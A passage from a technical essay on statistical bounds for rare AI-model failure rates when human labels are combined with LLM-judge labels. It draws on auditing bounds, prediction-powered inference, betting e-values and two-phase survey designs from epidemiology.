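$$U_0+\sum_{j=1}^{m}(U_j-U_{j-1})\,t_j$$

For 100 sampled dollars, the 95% bounds are U₀ = 0.0295 and U₁ = 0.0466. If the book total is $10 million and the sample contains no error, the limit is $295,000. If one sampled account is overstated by a tenth, treating it as completely wrong would raise the limit to $466,000. Stringer's formula adds only a tenth of that increase, which gives $312,100.

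The first term, U₀, allows for errors that the sample missed and assumes that each has a taint of 1. The limit can therefore never fall below $295,000, even if the books are perfect. Swinamer notes that in simulations the bound's coverage was often close to 100%. If the limit exceeds the amount that would matter to a reader of the accounts, the auditor must check more items or ask the client to change the figures, even though the books may be correct. In 1988, according to *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing*, nobody had proved that the bound always reaches its stated coverage or given even an intuitive explanation of the formula.

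Researchers looked for tighter bounds, including a Bayesian one by Cox and Snell that combines the sample with assumptions made in advance. Neter and Godfrey found that it gave reliable coverage in their simulations with an expected error rate of 10% and an expected taint of 40%. With those settings, the limit for 100 sampled dollars without an error is 0.0118, less than half of Stringer's 0.0295. Most of that reduction comes from assuming that undiscovered errors are probably partial. With the same assumption about the error rate but every taint equal to 1, the limit would be 0.027.

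A missed failure always has a taint of 1. When all taints are 1, the Stringer bound equals the exact binomial bound, so a developer gains nothing by using it.

The same is true of a newer method for estimating the average of amounts that lie between known limits. Gaffke proposed the test behind it and conjectured that it was valid, which Vlassis and Thomas proved in 2026. *A triply efficient finite-sample confidence interval for bounded means* (2026) shows that in large samples the resulting interval is as narrow as guaranteed coverage allows. But *Exact, narrow and fast* (2026) points out that for yes-or-no data it is the Clopper–Pearson interval, so better methods for partial errors don't lower the limit on missed failures.

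### Where accounts and judge labels differ

Auditors know the book value of every account, so the part of their estimate based on book values has no sampling error. A developer has to estimate the judge's flag rate, but with a million judge labels the sampling error in that rate is negligible.

Sampling by dollars helps auditors because it directs their effort to the accounts where the most money could be wrong. If each passed output counts as one dollar, the same method would sample uniformly from the outputs the judge passed. When the failure rate is 0.1%, a judge with 60% recall and no false alarms passes 99.94% of outputs, so the sample would hardly differ from a uniform sample of all outputs. Predictions with more detail than a yes-or-no verdict could make a larger difference. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar and Xu, 2023) uses side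 information about each transaction, such as an AI model's prediction, to choose which ones to audit and to sharpen the estimate. Its intervals don't rely on the normal approximation. The gain is large if the information closely tracks the misstatements, and the method gradually stops using information that is unrelated to them.

Errors in accounts are also more common than missed failures in the running example. *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing* describes 55 sets of customer accounts with a median error rate of 2.4%, although an accounting firm had supplied these sets because they contained many errors. At that rate, a sample of 100 accounts would contain 2.4 errors on average, six times the number of missed failures expected among 1,000 human-labelled outputs.

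An auditor wants to know the total for a fixed set of accounts and could in principle check them all, whereas a developer usually wants to know how often the model will fail on future outputs, which nobody can label yet. Mozer warns that providers often update language models without notice, so one version of the judge may label the outputs that experts check and a later version the rest. The rectifier would then correct for the errors of a judge that is no longer in use.

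## Certifying a model after 1,000 labels and no failures

A developer can replace the normal interval with an exact bound. After 1,000 human labels and no failures, the exact 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.299%, which the rule of three approximates as 0.3%. If a judge also reads a million more outputs and flags none of them, the bound doesn't fall unless the developer assumes something about the judge that they can't confirm from the human labels.

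Feng and colleagues define certification as rejecting the hypothesis that the failure rate is at or above a chosen tolerance. The serious mistake is to certify a model whose failure rate is at or above that tolerance, and a valid 95% bound keeps the chance of doing so to at most 5%. This guarantee has to hold at every sample size, for every model and every judge, because the developer doesn't know in advance which kind of judge they have.

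### Two models that produce the same data

If a model never fails and a judge never flags its outputs, every evaluation will yield no expert-identified failures and no flags. Let U₀ be the upper bound that some procedure reports for these data.

Now suppose a flawed model fails at a rate q, and every failure is of a kind the judge always passes. The judge again flags nothing, so the flawed model's data differ from the flawless model's only if a failure turns up among the 1,000 human-labelled outputs. The chance that none does is (1−q)¹⁰⁰⁰, and in that case the procedure gives the same U₀.

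Suppose U₀ were below 0.299%. Then some q lies between the two, and for a flawed model with that failure rate

$$\Pr(\text{bound}<\theta)\;\ge\;(1-q)^{1000}\;>\;0.05$$

The bound would be too low more than 5% of the time, so the procedure wouldn't be valid. A procedure that reported just under 0.1% for these data would be wrong about 37% of the time for a model that fails once in a thousand outputs. One that reported just under 0.2% would be wrong 13.5% of the time for a model that fails twice in a thousand.

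This argument doesn't depend on the number of judge labels, so a billion would do no better than a million. Adding a second judge doesn't help either, because the flawed model's failures can be ones that both judges pass. Sending the experts more of the flagged outputs doesn't help because none of these failures is flagged.

The proof needs a small change if the judge flags some outputs. If it flags the same share of outputs for both models, and the flawed model's failures are no more likely to be flagged than its acceptable outputs, then every possible dataset without a failure is exactly (1−q)¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely under the flawed model as under the flawless one. For the flawless model, a valid procedure can therefore report a bound below q in at most 0.05/(1−q)¹⁰⁰⁰ of samples, which is 14% for q = 0.1% and 37% for q = 0.2%. A procedure could reach those shares by deciding at random when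 to report a bound below q, and if it used the judge's flags to decide, they would serve only as a source of randomness.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) distinguishes what revealed labels establish from what random sampling adds. In a fixed batch of a million outputs with 1,000 labelled acceptable, the labels alone are compatible with any failure rate up to 99.9%. The bound falls to 0.299% because the experts labelled a random sample. The judge's labels can lower it further only with some evidence or assumption about how they relate to the true labels. If the developer could assume that the judge catches at least 60% of failures, and it flagged none of the million outputs, the bound would be about 0.0005%. But a human sample without failures provides no information about the judge's recall, so all of that improvement would come from the assumption.

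### How many labels a certificate takes

The same argument gives the number of labels needed. To certify a failure rate below 0.1%, the developer needs (1 − 0.001)ⁿ to be at most 0.05, which takes 2,995 human labels without a failure, with or without a judge. If the plan allows for a failure or two, the sample has to be larger:

| Failure rate to rule out | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
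|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 47,437 | 62,956 |

The developer must settle the plan before labelling. Someone who starts with 2,995 labels, finds a failure and then extends the sample to 4,742 has had two chances to pass, so the total risk of error is above 5%.

A larger sample that allows one failure also makes a good model less likely to fail the test. A model that fails on one in 10,000 outputs, a tenth of the 0.1% tolerance, has a 74% chance of getting through 2,995 labels without a failure. With 4,742 labels and one failure allowed, its chance of passing is 92%.

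These counts differ sharply from the usual advice on planning a study with a judge. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) calculates how many human labels a study needs to reach a target precision, and Chen, Guo and Li's rule of thumb is that predictions reduce that number by a fraction ρ². In the running example, the judge without false alarms has a ρ² of 0.60, so the rule would cut 2,995 labels to 1,198. A developer who certified a model after 1,198 labels with no failures would pass one with a failure rate of 0.1% about 30% of the time if the judge never flagged its failures. Chen, Guo and Li state that their formulas rest largely on the normal approximation, and report noticeable departures with fewer than 20 labelled samples. When failures are rare, even thousands of samples can be too few for the approximation to hold.

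### Samples that contain failures

The proof covers samples in which the experts find nothing. Once they find failures, a judge can lower the bound without any assumption about its quality. Write p for the flag rate and split the failure rate into failures the judge flags and failures it misses:

$$\theta=\Pr(Y=1,F=1)+\Pr(Y=1,F=0)\;\le\;p+\Pr(Y=1,F=0)$$

The failure rate is the rate of failures the judge flags plus the rate of failures it misses. The rate of flagged failures can't exceed the judge's overall flag rate, which can be estimated precisely from a million judge labels. The number of missed failures among the human-labelled outputs follows a binomial distribution, so the exact bound applies to it. *Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Einbinder, Ringel and Romano, 2024) uses this split for yes-or-no losses.

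Suppose the experts find five failures in 1,000 outputs. Their labels alone give an upper bound of 1.05% on the failure rate. If the judge caught three of the five and flags 0.3% of the million outputs, the exact bound for two misses is 0.63%, and adding the flag rate gives 0.93%. If the judge caught all five and flags 0.5% of outputs, the bound for no misses is 0.30% and the total is 0.80%.

The gain arises because each failure raises the exact bound by more than the failure's share of the sample. Each of the first five failures among 1,000 labels raises the bound by between 0.135 and 0.175 percentage points. A flagged failure instead adds about 0.1 points through the flag rate, which has little uncertainty because it is based on a million labels. The increase is therefore only about 0.04 to 0.07 points smaller for each caught failure.

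At the running example's failure rate of 0.1%, there are few failures to save on. With no false alarms the judge flags 0.06% of outputs, and the bounds for the most common samples are these:

| Failures in the human sample | Probability | Humans alone | With the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8% | 0.299% | 0.359% |
| One, caught | 22.1% | 0.474% | 0.359% |
| One, missed | 14.7% | 0.474% | 0.534% |
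| Two, both caught | 6.6% | 0.628% | 0.359% |
| Two, one missed | 8.8% | 0.628% | 0.534% |
| Two, both missed | 2.9% | 0.628% | 0.688% |

The judge makes the bound worse when the sample contains no failures, or when the only failure is one the judge missed. In both cases, the developer has to add the flag rate to the bound they would have had without a judge. The judge lowers the bound only in the 45% of samples that contain at least one caught failure, and raises it by 0.06 points in the other 55%. Averaged over all samples, the bound is 0.43% with the judge and 0.47% without.

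The developer can't calculate both bounds and report the lower one with 95% confidence. Each bound is wrong up to 5% of the time, so the lower one could be wrong up to 10% of the time. Limiting each bound's error rate to 2.5% would restore the 95% guarantee, but would raise the human-only bound after no failures from 0.299% to 0.368%.

All these figures treat the flag rate as known. In practice it needs its own upper bound, which uses some of the allowed 5% error. Einbinder and colleagues recommend allocating much less of that error to the flag rate than to missed failures, since there are far more judge labels than human ones. With 0.5 percentage points for the flag rate and 4.5 for missed failures, the two bounds in the five-failure example rise from 0.93% to 0.96% and from 0.80% to 0.83%. With no failures in the running example, the bound rises from 0.36% to 0.38%.

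False alarms raise the split bound much more, because it counts every flag as a possible failure, whereas plain PPI subtracts the false alarms that the experts find. With f = 0.01, the judge flags 1.06% of outputs, so the split bound is at least about 1.36%. That is more than four times the bound from human labels alone when the sample contains no failures.

A judge without false alarms can still make a model more likely to pass certification, because failures it catches in the human sample no longer count against the model. For the model that fails once in 10,000 outputs, a judge that catches 60% of failures flags 0.006% of outputs. To certify the model below 0.1%, the developer needs 3,186 labels without a missed failure, slightly more than the 2,995 needed without a judge, but the chance of passing rises from 74% to 88%.

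With many more labels, the gain approaches what the sample multiplier implies. If 100,000 human labels contain 100 failures and the judge misses 40 of them, the bound is 0.118% from human labels alone and 0.112% with the judge. The judge makes the margin above the true rate a third smaller, close to the 37% reduction implied by a multiplier of 2.5.

### Bounds built from bets

Several versions of PPI have guarantees beyond large-sample validity, but such a guarantee helps here only if it covers the interval. The estimator of Wu and colleagues, for example, is unbiased at every sample size, but its interval still relies on a normal approximation. Because their original variance estimate is sometimes too small, they add a correction, which is a weighted sum of squared differences between labels and predictions. When a yes-or-no judge agrees with every human label, this correction is zero and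 the interval still collapses.

Most of the versions with a real finite-sample guarantee use betting, an approach that *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) developed for averages of values between known limits. To test whether the failure rate could be as high as m, start with one unit of play money and, before each label, stake some of it on the output being acceptable. The odds are set so that the bettor can't expect to gain if the failure rate really is m or higher. After n labels the money is

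$$\prod_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(1+\lambda_i(m-Y_i)\bigr),\qquad 0\le\lambda_i\le\frac{1}{1-m}$$

where λᵢ is now the size of the stake. If the failure rate is m or more, the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%. The procedure rules out every m for which it does. Statisticians call the final amount an e-value, meaning a quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the hypothesis is true.

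With the largest stake allowed, each acceptable output multiplies the money by 1/(1−m), so 1,000 of them multiply it by (1−m)⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The smallest m for which that reaches 20 is 0.299%, which matches the human-only bound. But at that stake, a single failure loses all the money. A bettor who stakes half as much loses only half the money at each failure, but needs about 6,000 labels with no failures to certify a rate below 0.1%, or 7,400 with one failure. Betting also lets the developer check the result after every label and stop as soon as the money reaches 20, which the fixed plans above don't allow.

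Better staking strategies can't beat the 0.299% limit for 1,000 clean labels, because the proof covers every valid method. *Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data* (2026) derives its stakes from an idealised experiment with normal data, and its interval is as narrow as the normal interval in large samples, but the same limit applies to it.

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), the paper that introduced the method, includes a betting version in its appendix. This version calculates separate intervals for the flag rate and the rectifier, divides the permitted error between them and adds the results. It also caps stakes at half the maximum. When the judge and the experts agree on all 1,000 outputs, the rectifier's upper limit is about 0.74%, even if the rectifier is given the whole 5% error allowance. Adding the flag rate of 0.06% brings the prediction-powered limit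 to 0.80%, compared with a two-sided Clopper–Pearson limit of 0.37% from the human labels alone. The cap accounts for most of the difference. A one-sided version without it would lower the rectifier's limit to 0.299%.

### A million small bets

*Prediction-Powered E-Values* (Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert, 2025) describes a procedure that bets on every output, including those without a human label. Each output goes to an expert with probability π. The judge's label settles the bet unless an expert also labels the output, in which case the procedure corrects the judge's result by adding the difference between the human and judge outcomes, divided by π. Dividing by π makes up for the outputs that no expert checked, so the e-value stays valid however poor the judge is.

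The correction can be large. With 1,000 human labels among a million outputs, π is 0.001, and a missed failure that reaches an expert counts a thousand times over. To stop the money from going negative, the stake must be no more than

$$\lambda\le\frac{\pi}{1-\pi m}\approx 0.001$$

Each output that the judge passes and no expert calls a failure then multiplies the money by about 1 + 0.001m. A million of them multiply it by about e^(1000m), which reaches 20 when m is 0.30%. These outputs add a million bets, but each is a thousandth of the size, so the bound is the same as from the human labels alone. At this stake, all the money is again lost if an expert finds one failure that the judge missed.

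*Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets* (Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro, 2024) describes a closely related method, starting with a version that uses no predictions. This version treats unlabelled outputs as acceptable and multiplies each labelled failure by 1/π. Its cap on the stake and its bound after a sample with no failures are the same as those of the prediction-powered method, so having the judge read the million outputs does not change that bound.

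Csillag and colleagues also prove that their e-value grows nearly as fast as one based on human labels for every output, provided the predictions are close to the truth. But the theorem compares two e-values with the same small stakes, so it doesn't show that the bound can fall from 0.30% to anything near the 0.0003% that an unrestricted bettor would reach with a million clean human labels.

Their experiments involve more common events and label a larger share of the data. In one, they estimated the prevalence of diabetes from survey answers, with 1% of people labelled, and got narrower intervals than either standard PPI or the labelled data alone. In another, they monitored the error rate of a model that predicts forest cover, with 0.5% labelled, and detected a deliberate deterioration much sooner than a test using only the labels. Neither experiment tests a failure rate near one in a thousand,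 and the stakes they used for diabetes would be a poor choice at that rate. Those stakes allow bets in both directions, and a bet that the rate is higher than m wins so much on a rare failure that the cap has to be very tight. Applied to 1,000 clean labels among a million outputs, they would give an upper bound of about 5.3%. Restricting the bets to one direction brings the bound back to 0.30%.

*Extending Prediction-Powered Inference through Conformal Prediction* (2025) replaces the single predicted label with a set of plausible labels. Its e-values are nearly as powerful as those from full human labelling when the sets are small and rarely leave out the true label. The second condition is weak when failures are rare, because even a judge that passes everything meets it.

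### Prediction-powered risk control

Einbinder and colleagues had the slightly different aim of choosing a setting for a system, such as how cautious it should be, that keeps its error rate below a target. Their procedure moves through the settings in a fixed order, calculates an upper bound on the error rate at each one, and stops when the bound reaches the target. The guarantee that the error rate stays below the target therefore depends on the bound being valid.

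Besides the split bound, the paper offers a more general one that avoids dividing the permitted error. It pairs each human-labelled output with its own block of 1,000 judge labels and adds the block's flag rate to the difference between the human and judge labels for that output. The resulting 1,000 values are independent, so the betting method can bound their average directly. But each value could be as high as 2, if the judge flagged everything in the block and missed a failure in the human-labelled output. Allowing for values that high roughly doubles the bound when no failures are found. In the running example, the bound is about 0.66% even with the largest stakes.

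A finite-sample guarantee also rules out the main safeguard of PPI++, which is to tune the weight λ on the judge using the same labels. Einbinder and colleagues point out that this tuning would void the guarantee, so they leave λ at 1 by default. A developer who sees that the judge performs poorly can't lower λ unless they have set aside extra labels to tune it.

They tested the bounds on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The system returned a set of possible labels for each image. The target was to omit the correct label at most 15% of the time, with a 10% risk of exceeding that rate. The judge was an image classifier that was correct about 81% of the time. With small human samples, the split bound did better than both the human-only bound and the general method. With a few thousand labels, the general method was tighter. The version based on the normal approximation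 was less cautious but not always valid. With 130 human labels, it exceeded the target in 18% of trials instead of the allowed 10%.

A judge can improve an exact bound in practice, but this test favoured the judge in two ways. First, the error rate was near 15%, which means about 20 failures in a sample of 130, whereas the expected number in the running example is one in 1,000. Second, the judge couldn't raise a false alarm. It counted a set as wrong only if the set left out the classifier's top choice, and because of how the sets were built, any such set also left out the correct label.

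## Surveys of rare disorders that screen first

In the running example, the judge flags about 11 of 1,000 outputs chosen at random for human labelling and passes the other 989. Epidemiologists studying a rare disorder often give everyone a cheap screening test, then send a subsample to an expert for diagnosis, choosing a much larger share of the people who screened positive. If a developer chooses outputs this way, using the judge with a 1% false alarm rate, 1,000 human labels give as much precision as about 2,000 would without a judge. With the same judge and randomly chosen outputs, they give as much as 1,034 would.

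### The two phases

Statisticians call this a two-phase design. Newman, Shrout and Bland (1990), in *The efficiency of two-phase designs in prevalence surveys of mental disorders*, worked out how the design would have changed a survey of 3,258 residents of Edmonton, Canada. The screening test was the General Health Questionnaire, and the diagnosis came from the Diagnostic Interview Schedule, a structured psychiatric interview.

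The diagnosed people are no longer typical of the population, so a plain average of their results is too high. If experts label 110 flagged outputs and 890 passed ones in the running example, they will find 6.6 failures on average. That is 0.66% of the sample, when the true failure rate is 0.1%. The remedy is to average each group separately and weight it by its share of all outputs. With p for the flag rate, the estimate is

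$$\hat\theta=p\,\bar Y_{\text{flagged}}+(1-p)\,\bar Y_{\text{passed}}$$

Alonzo and Pepe (2003), in *Estimating Disease Prevalence in Two-Phase Studies*, compare several ways of making this correction. Re-weighting divides each diagnosis by the person's chance of selection, so someone with a 1 in 50 chance stands for 50 people. Imputation uses the diagnosed people to predict the probability of disease for everyone, then averages the predictions. Alonzo and Pepe prefer a third method, the semiparametric efficient estimator, which is about as precise as the others and more robust. It starts from the predictions and adds a re-weighted correction:

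$$\hat\theta=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[m_i+\frac{\xi_i}{\pi_i}(Y_i-m_i)\right]$$

Here mᵢ is the prediction, πᵢ is the chance of selection, and ξᵢ is 1 for people the expert diagnoses and 0 for everyone else. If πᵢ is the same for everyone and mᵢ is the judge's label, this is essentially PPI. If the screen is yes-or-no and πᵢ is each group's actual sampling fraction, all three methods reduce to the weighted average above.

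That average needs no λ, so it avoids the error that PPI++ adds by estimating λ from one or two caught failures. It is also unbiased at every sample size if the developer fixes the split in advance.

### When a screening test pays for itself

Newman and colleagues found that screening first can make prevalence estimates more efficient in situations likely in practice, but that the gain may be too small to justify the extra complexity. *Two-Phase Sampling for Simultaneous Prevalence Estimation and Case Detection* (2004) is less favorable, describing two-phase designs as "not necessarily justified on efficiency grounds".

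Whether a two-phase survey is more precise than a single-phase survey for the same budget depends on the test's accuracy, the prevalence, and how much more a diagnosis costs than a test. Bekmetjev, VanBruggen and colleagues (2012) tabulated many combinations in *The Cost-Effectiveness of Reclassification Sampling for Prevalence Estimation*. When the test had 80% sensitivity and specificity and a diagnosis cost five times as much as a test, the single-phase survey was more precise at prevalences of 10% and above. The two-phase survey was more precise at 1% and 5%, and in every combination with a more accurate test or a more expensive diagnosis.

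The gain from screening first can be small. With that 80% test, a prevalence of 1% and a diagnosis that costs five times as much as the test, the best two-phase survey has a variance only about 6% lower than a single-phase survey costing the same. With a test that is 99% accurate and a diagnosis that costs 100 times as much as the test, the variance is about one-fourteenth that of the single-phase survey.

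Judge labels are usually cheap enough to put developers at the favourable end of this range, and developers don't need a million of them. The judge has to label about 10,400 outputs to flag the 110 that the experts will label. If a judge label costs a thousandth of a human label, those 10,400 labels add the cost of about ten human labels, while a million would double the total cost. The smaller number gives nearly the same precision, with a multiplier of 1.99 instead of 2.00.

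Bekmetjev and colleagues also propose a method that needs no expert. It runs the imperfect test twice on some people and infers its accuracy from how often the two results disagree. The method assumes that the errors on the two runs are independent and that the ratio of specificity to sensitivity is known. The first assumption is doubtful for a language model judge, which will probably repeat many of its mistakes when asked twice about the same output. Low prevalence is a problem even when both assumptions hold. In one of their simulations, with a prevalence of 0.1% and a test that was 80% accurate, the average estimate was 3.0%, thirty times the true value.

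### Splitting 1,000 human labels

As before, a and c are the failure rates among flagged outputs (5.7%) and passed ones (0.04%). If n₁ labels go to flagged outputs and n₀ to passed ones, the variance is

$$\frac{p^2a(1-a)}{n_1}+\frac{(1-p)^2c(1-c)}{n_0}$$

At the best split, moving one label from either group to the other would bring no gain. One more label in a group lowers that group's term by roughly the term divided by the number of labels, so the split is best when

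$$\frac{p^2a(1-a)}{n_1^2}=\frac{(1-p)^2c(1-c)}{n_0^2}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\frac{n_1}{n_0}=\frac{p\sqrt{a(1-a)}}{(1-p)\sqrt{c(1-c)}}$$

Each group gets labels in proportion to its size times its standard deviation. Survey statisticians call this Neyman allocation. In the running example, the product is 0.0024 for flagged outputs and 0.0199 for the rest, so flagged outputs get 11% of the labels, ten times as many as they would get under random labelling.

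Recall and the false alarm rate give a simpler form. Since pa = θr and p(1−a) = (1−θ)f, the first product is the square root of θ(1−θ)rf, and the second is the square root of θ(1−θ)(1−r)(1−f). Dividing the human-only variance by the variance at the best split gives

$$\text{multiplier}=\frac{1}{\left(\sqrt{rf}+\sqrt{(1-r)(1-f)}\right)^2}$$

With the best split, the multiplier no longer depends on the failure rate θ, and for this judge it is 2.0 whether the model fails 20% of the time or once in 10,000 outputs. At a failure rate of 20%, random labelling already achieves 2.0, so choosing the split adds no gain. The best split raises the multiplier from 1.28 to 2.0 at a failure rate of 1%, and from 1.03 to 2.0 at 0.1%.

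Under random labelling, flagged outputs account for 59% of the remaining variance, because 11 labels give only a rough estimate of how many flags are false alarms. With 110 labels, their contribution falls by about 90%. The contribution from passed outputs rises slightly, because they get about 100 fewer labels, and now makes up 89% of the total. A judge with the same recall and no false alarms would have a multiplier of 2.5, so the split removes most of the loss of precision caused by false alarms. It can't reduce the number of failures the judge misses, and 890 of the 1,000 labels still go to outputs that the judge passed.

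The next table gives the result of other splits:

| Labels on flagged outputs | Labels on passed outputs | Failures found, on average | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.6 (random labelling) | 989.4 | 1.0 | 1.03 |
| 50 | 950 | 3.2 | 1.86 |
| 110 | 890 | 6.6 | 2.00 |
| 200 | 800 | 11.7 | 1.90 |
| 500 | 500 | 28.5 | 1.24 |
| 900 | 100 | 51.0 | 0.25 |

Spending anywhere from 50 to 200 labels on flagged outputs is nearly as good as the optimum, so rough guesses at the judge's recall and false alarm rate are enough to plan the study. Experts commonly check mainly what the judge flags, which is much worse. The multiplier falls below 1 once the share of labels on flagged outputs exceeds the judge's recall, here 60%.

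Developers may still want more flagged outputs than the optimum, because they need examples of failures to study and fix. Epidemiologists face the same conflict when a survey is also meant to find patients for a clinical trial. *Two-Phase Sampling for Simultaneous Prevalence Estimation and Case Detection* assigns different hypothetical costs to investigating cases and non-cases, then looks for the cheapest design. The variant that found the most cases also had the largest standard errors. In the running example, an even split finds more than four times as many failures as the optimal split, but its variance is 61% higher.

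Measuring the judge's recall requires yet another split. *Efficient study designs to assess the accuracy of screening tests* considers a test with a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.99. When the goal is to estimate sensitivity, 6.2% of the diagnosed people should be test-positive, compared with 1.7% under equal sampling. For the judge in the running example, the corresponding share is about 8%.

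The multiplier is again a poor guide to interval coverage. The 890 passed outputs contain 0.36 missed failures on average, and 70% of samples contain none. A 95% normal interval contains the true failure rate about 72% of the time. This is better than the 33% for plain PPI with a judge that raises no false alarms, because uncertainty about the flagged outputs gives the interval some width even when the sample contains no missed failures. A sample of 890 passed outputs with no failures is also still consistent with a missed-failure rate of about 0.33%.

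### Judges with high recall and many false alarms

The safety judges measured in recent studies had high recall, but so many false alarms that they hardly helped under random labelling at a failure rate of 0.1%. The best split changes that:

| Judge tested in | Multiplier, random labelling | Multiplier, best split | Labels on flagged outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Remembering More*, without memory | 1.019 | 5.6 | 49% |
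| *Remembering More*, with memory | 1.005 | 4.0 | 81% |
| *SARSteer* | 1.006 | 4.3 | 76% |
| *Safe in the Future* | 1.005 | 2.2 | 50% |
| Running example | 1.034 | 2.0 | 11% |

If the first judge kept its recall of 95% and its false alarm rate of 4.5%, using it with 1,000 human labels would give the same precision as 5,600 human labels alone. For estimating a rare failure rate with a two-phase design, a judge that flags too much is therefore better than one that misses too much. This reverses the earlier advice for random labelling, which was to accept lower recall in exchange for fewer false alarms.

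These multipliers depend on recall estimates based on very few misses. *Remembering More* counted four missed failures without memory and two with it. If the first judge's recall were 80% on the model in question, the planned split would give a multiplier of 2.2 instead of 5.6. The developer would be unlikely to notice, because the 500 or so labelled outputs that the judge passed would contain only about 0.1 missed failures on average.

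### Stratified PPI

*Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) generalises this design. The developer divides the inputs into groups, or strata, whose shares of all inputs are known. Experts then label a set number of outputs from each stratum, and the judge labels many more. PPI++ produces an estimate for each stratum, using a separate weight λ for each, and the final estimate is the average of these, weighted by each stratum's share of the inputs.

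A separate λ for each stratum helps when the judge is better in some strata than in others. Fisch and colleagues give the example of a judge that can check a factual answer about a capital city but struggles with an open question about cooking a hamburger. They prove that, in large samples, the variance of the estimated average is at most that of ordinary PPI++. They approximate the best number of labels per stratum because it depends on variances that nobody knows beforehand.

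If the strata are "flagged" and "passed", the judge's label is the same for every output within a stratum. The PPI++ correction is then zero for any λ, and stratified PPI becomes the epidemiologists' weighted average. The intervals from stratified PPI rely on a normal approximation within each stratum, which is poor for a stratum with 0.36 expected failures.

Developers can combine stratification, unequal allocation and a PPI correction, which makes it hard to tell which one produces the gain. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) separated their effects using human preferences between chatbot answers and judgements of whether answers were supported by their cited evidence. They divided outputs into ten bins by judge score and labelled a number from each bin in proportion to its size. Adding the best fixed correction then reduced the mean squared error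 by only another 1% to 5%. Unequal allocation sometimes gained more, but it raised the error where the judge's scores were confident and the human labels disagreed with each other.

Liu and colleagues therefore recommend starting with proportional sampling. This is sensible for common outcomes, where a poorly chosen unequal allocation can lose more precision than a good one would gain. At a failure rate of 0.1%, however, proportional sampling is hardly better than random labelling, because almost all the benefit of the two-phase design comes from unequal allocation.

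### Graded scores

A yes-or-no verdict treats all passed outputs alike. Many judges can also give a score, and some passed outputs will have scores just below the threshold for a flag. Suppose these borderline outputs make up 5% of the total and contain three quarters of the failures that the judge in the running example misses. With three groups, the best split becomes:

| Group | Share of outputs | Failures per million outputs | Human labels |
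|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1.1% | 600 | 153 |
| Borderline | 5.0% | 300 | 241 |
| Clearly passed | 93.9% | 100 | 606 |

The multiplier rises from 2.0 to 3.9. The score helps because the developer can use it to decide where to look for missed failures. With random labelling, the same three groups would give a multiplier of only 1.04.

Epidemiologists use graded scores in the same way. *Study protocol* describes a survey of autism among adults on acute mental health wards in which a patient's chance of a diagnostic interview depends on their questionnaire score. A single cut-off would exclude everyone below it from the interviews, leaving no way to estimate how many of them are autistic.

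This assumes that missed failures tend to have higher scores than acceptable outputs. If they score about the same, the borderline group contains few of them and the extra labels there are mostly wasted.

### Choosing each output separately

Active statistical inference gives every output its own chance of human review. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, use a machine-learning model to decide which labels to collect, and their estimator reduces to PPI if every output has the same chance. The best chance of review is proportional to the typical size of the judge's error on outputs of that kind:

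$$\pi_i\propto\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\left[(F_i-Y_i)^2\mid\text{output }i\right]}$$

This rule works poorly when the judge flags few outputs and most of its flags are wrong. In the running example, the error is 1 on 94% of flagged outputs and on 0.04% of passed ones. The rule takes the square roots of these rates, so a flagged output is 48 times as likely to be reviewed as a passed one, and a third of the labels go to flagged outputs. If the estimate also counts each flag as a certain failure, the multiplier is only 1.10. Tuning λ afterwards raises it to 1.6. If the developer instead replaces each flag with the actual probability that a flagged output is a failure, 5.7%, a flagged output is only about 11 times as likely to be reviewed, and the rule gives the best split, with a multiplier of 2.0.

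*Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models under the name confidence-driven inference. The language model outputs a label and a confidence level for each text. Humans label texts in batches, and after each batch or so a second model is trained to predict the size of the language model's errors from its confidence levels. Those predictions set the chances of human review for the next texts. The final estimate divides each correction by the text's chance of review and uses a tuned λ.

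They tested it with GPT-4o on politeness, opinions about global warming and political bias. They estimated two prevalences, the shares of left-leaning and right-leaning news articles, and both were around 30% to 45%. With 500 human labels, using the method was equivalent to having 30% more labels for left-leaning articles and 64% more for right-leaning ones. Choosing labels at random gained 21% and 61%, so most of the benefit for these prevalences came from using the language model at all. Active selection mattered more for the other quantities, such as the effect of particular words on perceived politeness. Coverage was at or above the 90% target in all five tasks.

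At those prevalences, 500 random labels contain at least 150 positives. In the running example, a first batch of 100 random labels has a 96% chance of containing no missed failure. The model that predicts errors would then predict that the judge is never wrong about outputs it passes, and would give those outputs almost no chance of review.

Small pilot samples can cause problems even when the outcome is common. Liu and colleagues compared a learned allocation with one based on scores alone. After they moved the learned allocation closer to the score-based one, it reduced the error for 17 of 19 question-answering systems but in only one of eight tests on preference data. On the question-answering systems, the 95% intervals covered the truth 88% to 94% of the time. Coverage was even lower for selective labelling in Wu and colleagues' card fraud tests, where positives were rare.

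### One miss that counts 20,000 times

Dividing by the chance of review keeps these estimates unbiased, but it gives a large weight to any failure found where none was expected. In a random sample of 1,000 from a million outputs, each failure stands for 1,000 outputs and adds 0.1 percentage points to the estimate. Under the best two-group split, a failure the judge missed stands for about 1,100 outputs, only slightly more.

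Suppose a developer trusts the judge more than that and gives each passed output a 1 in 20,000 chance of expert review. About 50 labels go to passed outputs and 950 to flagged ones. The million outputs contain 400 missed failures, so the experts will find 0.02 of them on average.

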